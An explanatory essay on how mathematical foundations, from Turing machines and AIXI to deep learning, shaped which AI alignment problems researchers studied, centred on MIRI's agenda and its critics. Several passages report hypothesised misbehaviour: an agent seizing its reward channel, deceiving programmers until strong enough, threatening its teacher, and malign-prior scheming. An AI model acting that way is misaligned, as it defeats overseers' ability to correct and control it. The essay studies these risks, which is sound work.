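# How assumed mathematical foundations shaped which alignment problems got studied

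## Two bodies of mathematics and how they could steer research

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Early research drew mostly on computability theory, mathematical logic and decision theory, as in the 2014 agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Later research has drawn mostly on statistics, reinforcement learning and the theory of deep learning, and paper counts show how large the shift has been.

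The problems changed along with the mathematics. Many early papers concerned an idealised agent reasoning about itself or a copy of itself. A typical later paper concerns a neural network that behaves well on its training data and badly on other inputs. The new mathematics may have caused this change, since people tend to work on what they have the means to work on. Researchers may instead have picked the mathematics to suit problems they already cared about, or both may have changed because AI systems did.

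Here, a toolkit means a body of mathematics together with its standard idealisations, the simplifications its users routinely make. These idealisations matter at least as much as the theorems.

### Computability, proof and expected utility

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936 to define precisely what it means to compute something. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square, and the square's contents and the machine's current state determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

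The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through the sum 3 + 4. A block of n + 1 ones represents the number n, so the tape starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one and turns the zero into a one, which leaves an unbroken block of nine. Then it goes back and erases one more, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it, however long that takes. The halting problem gives an example of a function that is not computable, since no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Because the definition allows unlimited tape and time, a proof that a function is uncomputable applies to every computer that anyone could build. A proof that a function is computable is a much weaker result, because some computable functions may need more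 memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both precise enough that a machine can check a proof line by line. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved from two axioms about addition, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) means the number after x. Since 1 is S(0), the second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first axiom reduces the inner sum to S(0), so the result is S(S(0)), which is 2. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, includes these axioms and others for multiplication and induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains two limits that Kurt Gödel proved on such systems. Any consistent system with enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute,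 and it cannot prove its own consistency.

Decision theory concerns choice under uncertainty. Its central quantity is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who writes a machine's goal in this form therefore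 has to get the sizes of the values right as well as their ranking.

### Reward, gradient descent and error on new data

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which actions bring reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching is the best way to find cans, but it runs down the battery, and the robot needs rescuing if the battery goes flat. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

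This overlaps with decision theory. A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes choosing such a policy as an instance of maximising expected utility. The two toolkits differ mainly in what researchers take as given. A decision theorist usually starts with an agent that already has probabilities and utilities and asks what it should do, while a reinforcement learning researcher usually asks how a system could learn a good policy from experience.

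Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the numbers inside a neural network. Suppose a very small model predicts an output by multiplying its input by a single number w, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w, its gradient, is −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. Increasing w by a tenth of the slope's size takes it to 2.6, which gives a prediction of 5.2 and a squared error of 0.64. Another step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A large network has billions of such numbers and adjusts them all at once, usually on small random batches of data, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance.

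Low error on the training data does not guarantee low error on new data. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that shows this clearly. They randomly shuffled the labels on the training examples, and deep networks still fitted every example. The networks necessarily did poorly on new examples, because the shuffling had left no pattern to learn.

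Classical statistics describes overfitting as a pattern in which, as a model's capacity grows, error on the training data keeps falling while error on new data starts to rise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a different pattern in large networks, called "double descent", in which error on new data falls, rises around the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as the model grows further.

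Fitting the training data also leaves much of a network's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on unseen inputs. Much of the later alignment literature concerns some version of this problem.

### Four ways a toolkit can steer

Gaps in a mathematical toolkit can become research problems in their own right. Researchers may leave out problems that they cannot express with the toolkit or make progress on, and they may miss a problem because one of the toolkit's idealisations assumes it away. The toolkit can also affect who enters the field, since people who lack the mathematics, or a taste for it, will tend to go elsewhere. These are only possibilities so far, but each resembles something in the history of other sciences.

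Researchers had long tied overfitting to a model's capacity. Experiments with shuffled labels showed that networks had enough capacity to memorise noise, yet the same networks generalised well on ordinary data. This was puzzling only to someone who expected capacity to determine how well a model generalises. According to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), attention then shifted towards the training procedure and the solutions it favours.

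Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *From Tools to Theories* that psychologists turned their own statistical methods into theories of the mind. Between 1940 and 1955 American experimental psychologists adopted statistical hypothesis testing, and by 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used it. Since the nineteenth century psychologists had held that a person detects a sound once it passes a fixed threshold. Tanner and Swets proposed in 1954 that the mind instead works like a statistician, weighing the consequences of two possible errors and setting a criterion for deciding between "signal" and "noise".

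That let researchers ask new questions, such as how an experimenter might shift a listener's criterion, and led them to collect a new kind of data, separate counts of false alarms and misses. Existing data did not prompt the theory, which Tanner and Swets admitted appeared inconsistent with most of the data available.

Gigerenzer strengthened this account by looking for cases from before the change. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgment that was formally equivalent to the later theory, but neither he nor his followers took it to mean that the mind works like a statistician. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik proposed that the organism is an intuitive statistician, and his colleagues mostly rejected the idea. Gigerenzer knew that two cases are not many, but they suggest that mathematics steers a field once researchers there use it routinely, and has little influence before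 then.

The history of significance tests also raises a doubt about whether mathematics itself steers research. Nineteenth-century astronomers assumed the theory was right and used the tests to throw out suspect observations, while psychologists assumed the data were right and used similar tests to throw out theories. Gigerenzer observed that a theory of mind built on the astronomers' habit would have looked quite different. The customs around the formulas, rather than the formulas themselves, determine whether researchers reject the data or the theory.

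The best-known case of filtering is probably the one Krugman describes in his own discipline in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan used economies of scale to explain poverty traps. A large modern factory is profitable only if the market is big enough, which requires many other factories to open too and pay good wages. The argument was influential for about fifteen years and then nearly vanished.

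Krugman thinks economists neglected the factory argument because they had come to expect formal models and couldn't build one for it, not because of evidence or ideology. They knew how to model perfect competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence prices. But economies of scale imply large firms, and nobody knew how to include those in a model of a whole economy. Arthur Lewis's work on surplus labour, which left out economies of scale, inspired a huge literature in the same period. In 1989 Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny gave the factory argument a simple formal treatment. Krugman's streamlined version takes three pages, two equations and one diagram, and he wonders whether someone could have written it in 1955.

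Krugman nonetheless defends the demand for models. The verbal argument made poverty traps sound inevitable, but in the formal version a trap exists only when the extra wage that modern firms must pay falls in a middle range. Below that range the economy always industrialises, and above it the economy never does. Demanding models can therefore filter out confusion as well as insight, and the filtering may be temporary. In *Economical with the 'truths'*, a review of a book by Krugman, Ormerod argued that the sociology of knowledge explains such losses much better than a purely technical account does, which would make the missing mathematics partly an excuse.

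Unlike filtering, hiding may go unnoticed. An economist of 1970 could have named the missing piece, but an idealisation that everyone makes is harder to see. Gigerenzer's example is a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave their subjects. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in an accident as blue. How likely is it that the cab was blue? Bayes's rule, with the city's mix of cabs as the starting odds, gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41. The median answer was 0.80, which Tversky and Kahneman classed as an error. But statisticians disagree about the right starting odds and even about the right method, and defensible answers run from 0.28 to 0.82. On Gigerenzer's account, psychologists had learned statistics from textbooks that presented it as a single uncontroversial method, so they tried to explain why people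 deviate from the correct answer and largely ignored which statistical model a person might be using.

Both of alignment's toolkits contain assumptions that could work this way. A Turing machine has unlimited time, which removes any difficulty that comes from being unable to check everything. In reinforcement learning, the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the usual convention that the computation of reward is external to the agent and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". That is sensible for a robot collecting cans, but a robot that learned to trip its own can counter would break the assumption. To study that robot, a researcher would first have to put the counter inside the environment.

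The evidence for selection is thinner. Gigerenzer reports that by the early 1950s half the psychology departments in leading American universities required graduate students to learn statistical inference. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that LISP and Prolog were the favoured languages in AI until the mid-1990s, and that for most of that time teachers expected students to master at least one. Both languages are well suited to manipulating logical expressions but awkward for neural networks. Some people might have stayed away from these fields because of such requirements, but neither author shows that anyone did.

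### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Hooker's essay also gives reason for caution, because its main subject is hardware, not mathematics. She uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept them. Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors that were bad at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls such a lottery double-edged, since it also concentrates effort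 where progress is quick.

The availability of systems to test could similarly explain the change in alignment research, without any role for the mathematics. Before capable systems existed, researchers could do little besides theory. If this explanation is right, both theorists and experimenters should have begun studying each problem soon after the first systems that exhibited it appeared. If researchers instead neglected a problem for years after they could have tested it, and those with certain training neglected it more than others, their mathematical tools would be the more likely explanation.

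Beliefs about how advanced AI would be built are probably the hardest rival explanation to separate from the mathematical toolkit. Someone who expected advanced AI to come from a new theory of reasoning had good reason to study logic, and someone who expected it to come from larger neural networks had good reason not to. In either case, the belief would explain both the mathematics they used and the problems they chose. To separate the two explanations, it is useful to compare people who agreed about the route to advanced AI but had different training, and to compare the problems one person worked on before and after changing their mind about that route. Belief explains the choice of problems if that choice changes with the forecast, and the toolkit explains it if it varies with training.

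Funding leaves different evidence. Thinking Machines, which built a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out. If money drives a field, the number of people working in it should change after large grants or new company teams, and people without that money should carry on much as before. Such a pattern could explain how many people work on a problem, but little about who thought of it.

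Krugman's history suggests a sharper test for filtering. If a neglected problem revives as soon as someone finds a way to formalise it, without the appearance of a new system, funder or forecast, the lack of mathematics was probably what held it back. Thurstone's case is the opposite check, since the mathematics was available and nobody took the step. One can also compare how researchers with different toolkits treated the same problem, which can show that a toolkit changes how people state a problem but not why they chose it.

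Researchers' own explanations are useful but can be inaccurate. Gigerenzer cites the historian Gerald Holton, who found that physicists and textbook writers described Einstein's special relativity as a generalisation from Michelson's experiments, although those experiments had played only a slight part in the discovery. People tend to make their reasons neater in hindsight, and they are least likely to mention an assumption that hides a problem.

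The causes can also reinforce one another. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, adopts the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm shapes which new tools people develop. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and it is also hard to say how a field would have developed from different mathematics. Researchers may have chosen their mathematical tools because of a belief about AI, and having those tools may then have kept them working on problems that suited the tools after the belief had weakened. The clearest sign of this would be researchers who had given up the belief but kept working on the same problems without a new reason.

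## Solomonoff induction and MIRI's 2014 agenda

MIRI's agenda grew out of attempts to define ideal intelligence, assuming unlimited computing power. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. Much of the agenda came from asking where these ideals fail. The agenda became the main early programme for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

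### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out, and shorter programs get more weight than longer ones. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, gives data x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x.

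Here U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. If a coin toss decided each bit, 2^(−ℓ(p)) would be the chance of getting p, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The sum includes programs that never halt, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes, because only the beginning of a program's output matters.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the shorter program has 8/9 of the total weight and the longer one has 1/9. If the shorter program outputs 1 next and the longer one outputs 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the next bit turns out to be 0, the shorter program no longer fits the data and the longer one has all the weight. The full calculation includes infinitely many other programs that fit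 the data, though each very long one has very little weight.

Solomonoff induction is hard to beat as an ideal of prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) recount its main guarantee in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*: if some program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Choosing a different machine U changes this bound only by a constant. But no computer can calculate M exactly, because of the halting problem.

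### AIXI and what it leaves out

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for its action in cycle k, which is easier to follow in two parts:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

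W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The rule is easiest to read from the end. Each q is a candidate for the program that runs the environment, which takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length. W adds up the weights of all the programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Programs whose output doesn't match what AIXI has already seen therefore contribute nothing. The last cycle of AIXI's life is m, so rₖ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max assumes that AIXI will take the best action available in that later cycle. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the highest value, not the value itself.

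Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can press a left or a right button, and its two candidate programs are again 10 and 13 bits long. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.89, for left and 1/9 × 10, or about 1.11, for right. AIXI therefore presses right, even though the program that predicts a reward for right is probably wrong.

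Hutter described AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem but granted that it is more a definition than an algorithm. A computer can approximate AIXI's choices ever more closely, but there is no way to tell when it has reached the right one. Researchers built a much simplified version that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter and Shane Legg also used AIXI's goal to define an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI scores highest on this measure by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence.

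Three assumptions keep AIXI simple. First, it has unlimited computing power. Second, it stands outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can damage or rewrite it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. Third, its goal is supplied to it as a number on an input channel.

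### From idealisations to open problems

Each of these omissions led to problems on MIRI's list. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins with Solomonoff's achievement, a definition of good reasoning about the world. Such a definition has to specify which worlds are possible, how likely each one is at the outset, and how to score the reasoner. Solomonoff took the possible worlds to be the computable ones, treated simpler worlds as likelier, and scored the reasoner on how well it predicts its next observation.

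Solomonoff induction stops working once the agent is part of the world. A robot's computer is located among the things it reasons about and obeys the same physics. The robot should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knows how to say in general which worlds contain a given algorithm, or what it means for one of those worlds to be simpler than another. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of naturalized induction.

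An agent that does well on Legg and Hutter's measure is very good at making its reward input high, so Soares and Fallenstein expect it to find ways of seizing the input channel rather than doing whatever the reward was meant to encourage. They argue that punishing attempts to seize the channel would only give the agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

Hutter had considered similar possibilities for a robot with an AIXI "brain". He thought it would probably not hack its own reward, since that would likely end in its death and so in little reward over the long run, but he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher among the ways it might get more reward. AIXI shares reinforcement learning's usual assumption that the agent cannot tamper with its reward, but people noticed the problem with this assumption because they asked what would happen if someone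 built AIXI. People looking for flaws in an idealisation are probably less likely to miss the problems it assumes away than people who only want to use it.

The obvious remedy is to score the agent on what happens in the world instead of on its inputs. People state goals in terms of things like money or diamonds, but the agent's model of the world is a Turing machine and a record of its interactions, so this remedy requires a procedure for finding the diamonds in that model. Soares and Fallenstein named this the ontology identification problem, an ontology being the set of things assumed to exist in a theory or goal. They built on a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc about agents whose model of the world changes while their goals still refer to the old one.

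Some problems in the agenda come from removing one of AIXI's idealisations while keeping the others, especially unlimited computation. Removing unlimited computation itself raises the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to reason about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out. Other parts of the agenda owe much less to AIXI, including corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) and learning human values from examples. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* records that the agenda first appeared as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning.

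### How MIRI chose its problems

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) explains MIRI's method with a deliberately simple goal. A computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and some robotic factories, has only to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Nobody knows how to write the program, even if cost and side effects do not matter.

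The program would have to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and carry out the plan whose outcome contains the most diamond. Solomonoff induction supplies models in the form of Turing machines, which the agent treats as black boxes. The agent can find out what input a machine predicts but not how much diamond there is, because nothing marks which part of the machine's computation represents a carbon atom. Even if the agent located the atoms, it might no longer be able to identify them after discovering that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If a supervisor rewarded the agent by pressing a button, the programmers would not have to locate atoms, but the agent might try to take control of the button.

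In this approach, called unbounded analysis, researchers ask how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it in practice. MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, since no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching through every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 46 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the human world champion. But someone with Poe's understanding could not have begun to write a chess program even with unlimited computing power, and MIRI thought alignment researchers understood their own problem as poorly as Poe understood computer chess.

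MIRI therefore looked for problems that people would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". It then kept only those that were tractable, meaning researchers could do productive mathematical work on them right away; uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them; and critical, meaning nobody could safely leave them to an AI system. MIRI had three researchers at the time, whom it had selected for their proficiency in mathematics and computer science.

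This comes close to a written rule for the filtering Krugman described in economics, where people dropped ideas they could not put into a formal model. MIRI's rule would have excluded a problem that called for experiments and offered no mathematics. However, the rule existed at least partly because there were no systems to experiment on. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the necessary work. They had reason to prefer mathematics whatever their training, although their training may have made the preference easier to accept. The hiring policy could then have reinforced that preference, but a team of three is too small to show this.

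MIRI did not choose problems solely because they suited its mathematical tools. Program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, is a natural subject for logicians and would have been near the top of the list if mathematical fit had been the only criterion. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they left it out, mainly because an active community was already working on it.

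### Why generalisation counted as solved

MIRI divided the open problems of AI into two classes. The first contained problems that people already knew how to solve in principle, by brute force, but not in practice. The second contained problems that they didn't know how to solve even in principle. MIRI worked on the second class and placed deep learning in the first in a footnote.

The reasoning depends on an imaginary device. Suppose that an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program with enough computing power could consider every Turing machine up to some size as a theory of the box, discard those that contradict its experience, and give whichever answers the remaining ones predict will score well, with simpler machines counting for more. This is a bounded version of AIXI, and it would get very good at the task. The same goes for questions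 about a conversation, so both computer vision and language processing are solved in principle. (The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and alter the score.)

Generalisation, the step from training examples to new cases, is solved in the same sense. Hutter wrote that generalisation is essentially inductive inference, and Solomonoff's error bound shows that ideal inductive inference makes few mistakes. On this view, how well a neural network does on new data depends on how closely it approximates the ideal. MIRI thought questions about that approximation were important for making AI more capable but less urgent for making it safe.

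But a network does not approximate Solomonoff induction in any simple way. In the two-program example, the Solomonoff prior keeps both programs, with weights of 8/9 and 1/9. Gradient descent ends with a single network, which may behave like either program or neither, depending on how the training went. This looks like a real case of an idealisation hiding a problem, because the formula for M contains no training procedure. Questions about which solution training will find, including whether it will reliably find a harmful one, therefore do not come up.

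Still, Soares and Fallenstein gave bad generalisation some attention. They imagined teaching an agent human values from observations, with happy humans labelled "good" and suffering ones "bad". The simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the agent might then build many smiling animatronic figures. They turned this into a research problem called ambiguity identification, in which the agent should notice which questions its training data leave open and ask its operators about them. They added that the problem was not unique to learning values.

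The 2014 agenda and *MIRI's Approach* also discuss a case of something like distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. That design would not have worked in a room without a computer. MIRI concluded that testing is not enough and that people need to understand why a search process finds the solutions it does.

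So the brute-force criterion kept the general question of how learning systems extend their training to new cases off the list, but a narrower version survived under value learning. The filter against crowded problems would probably have excluded the general question too, since thousands of machine learning researchers already cared about generalisation. The mathematics itself does not exclude the subject, as the title *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows.

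### Dogmatic and malign priors

Two results count against at least the strong form of the claim that Solomonoff's framework hid bad generalisation. If that claim were true, the framework's users should have had trouble finding any examples.

In 2015, the year *MIRI's Approach* appeared, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI depends heavily on the choice of the universal machine U. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, but an agent that acts can get stuck. They constructed a prior they call dogmatic, which gives most of the weight to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but yields zero reward forever if the agent deviates.

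Suppose that this environment has 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary universal mixture of environments has 1/11, that average reward lies between 0 and 1, and that following the policy yields 0.3. Deviating has an expected value of at most 1/11 × 1, or about 0.09, so the agent keeps to its policy. While it does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the weights never change. The agent may keep getting 0.3 in a world where it could easily get 1. On a prediction task, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

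Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure therefore depend on U too, and for a suitable U even an agent that does nothing comes close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their proofs use contrived priors, which they suggest ruling out as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. Making the agent explore more would help it escape a bad prior, but it would also have to take actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

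This weakens MIRI's claim that people understood, roughly speaking, how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force. It also gives AIXI an analogue of inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias later became central to the study of neural networks, where it comes from the architecture and training procedure instead of from U.

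Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI researchers on related mathematics, went further and argued that the universal prior is malign. Mark Xu gives a fuller account of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate whole universes, because the laws of physics can be simple. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes and work out that someone elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. They could then make some easily located part of their universe reproduce that person's data exactly until an important moment, and afterward show whatever served their own purposes. The correct explanation of the data also has to specify where in its universe the data come from, which takes extra bits, so the manipulators' program may well be shorter. Like the 10-bit program in the earlier example, it would match the data and then go wrong, but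 here the beings would have intended both.

People who know the mathematics well disagree about this strange argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth describes his earlier objection that if an ideal reasoner takes seriously that it may be living in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then everyone else should too, and that this is correct reasoning rather than an attack. He has since partly changed his mind. Another objection is that beings in a computable universe cannot calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they would have to influence it using an approximation that might not be good enough.

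Whether or not the argument succeeds, it describes something that behaves well on all the data so far in order to pursue a different goal later. This is very close to scheming, which alignment researchers now discuss mostly in connection with trained neural networks. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by abramdemski, lists a post about whether the smallest circuit able to perform a task might be deceptive, which is a worry closer to systems that someone could build. The framework therefore allowed people to think about harmful generalisation, but because it has no training process, it led them to look for the cause in the list of hypotheses and their weights.

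### The 2016 review and Dewey's assessment

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was considering a grant to MIRI and asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's papers. Four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight were outside experts. Soares (2016) replied to the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The three papers dealt with theorem provers that reason about themselves, assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and learning to make predictions from feedback that may arrive after any length of delay.

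Many reviewers doubted that the problems mattered. One external reviewer liked the general area but thought the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps, in which case obstacles to formal proof would matter little. Another adviser complained that the results concerned behaviour in the limit rather than whether a particular system is behaving reasonably. This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a standard reinforcement learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future reward.

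This probably didn't surprise Soares much, since he had estimated in advance about a 60% chance of a "meh" from external reviewers for each of the two papers on prediction and probability. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed feedback incorrect. One reviewer then found several problems in its main proof, which were probably fixable, and MIRI posted clarifications.

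Soares's replies are some of the best evidence on how MIRI's mathematical tools affected its choices. When a reviewer objected that an algorithm ran in exponential time, he answered that MIRI was "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards". Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so any computable algorithm was progress by comparison. He also wrote that practical advanced AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He explained that MIRI used logic because it already had a large body of theory for stating claims about what programs do, and that MIRI would gladly switch to better tools when they appeared.

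That is close to an admission that the available mathematics determined how MIRI stated its problems. Soares's account of how MIRI chose them is less clear-cut. He believed that nobody could safely align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. Those beliefs about AI don't follow from knowing logic. But he also said that MIRI's researchers mostly found problems by imagining how they would design an aligned system on a Jupiter-sized computer and noting where they got stuck, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. He called the choice of which loose end to pursue "very much a question of mathematical intuition". A group with a different mathematical education would presumably have had different intuitions.

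Soares suspected that other researchers were also being steered. He hoped that some deep problems were just badly suited to the standard methods of computer science rather than especially hard, and this was one reason for MIRI to work on them.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own assessment of this part of MIRI's research. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down more detailed arguments for it. He agreed, for most or all of MIRI's reasons, that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason. But he had not found a single case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. His strongest examples of descriptions that had not helped were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, because they were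 so close to what MIRI hoped to produce and had existed for years.

Dewey gave about a 20% chance that such research, if it matured and little other alignment work was done, would significantly help people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other approaches might make the research unnecessary, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still favoured supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do the work if it turned out to matter. Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching trees of possible actions. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful basic theory.

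Dewey also counted the lack of support from AI researchers against the research. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unfamiliar mathematics and MIRI's position outside academia could both have put people off. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. The choice of problems that academics took up from the agenda is more informative. Academic AI researchers, including a group around Stuart Russell at Berkeley, worked on value specification and corrigibility, which can be stated without an ideal reasoner. Most of the problems they left alone came from MIRI's own mathematics.

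### AIXI inside its world

Work on naturalized induction continued after these assessments. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat its actions as part of the data, so that the same programs have to account for both what the agent sees and what it does. People had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they provided one.

Their test case is a very simple environment in which the agent's reward always equals its action, 0 or 1. They proved that certain sequences of actions would prevent the modified agent from ever becoming confident of this rule, which a person would spot at once. This happens because AIXI is uncomputable, so no program on its list of hypotheses can generate its own actions. However, the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence by itself. Rescaling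 the probabilities to add up to 1 also lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a solution that MIRI researchers published in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will output, even when that program can consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. The solution removes the separation between the agent and its world but still assumes unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

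Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same device for a different purpose. Most of them work at Google, and they study how AI agents can learn when other agents are learning too. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment's rules stay the same, which isn't true when the environment contains other learners. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and give more prior weight to simpler universes, counting themselves as part of the universe. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior leads each agent to expect others like it to act as it does. They point out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models also predict both actions and observations.

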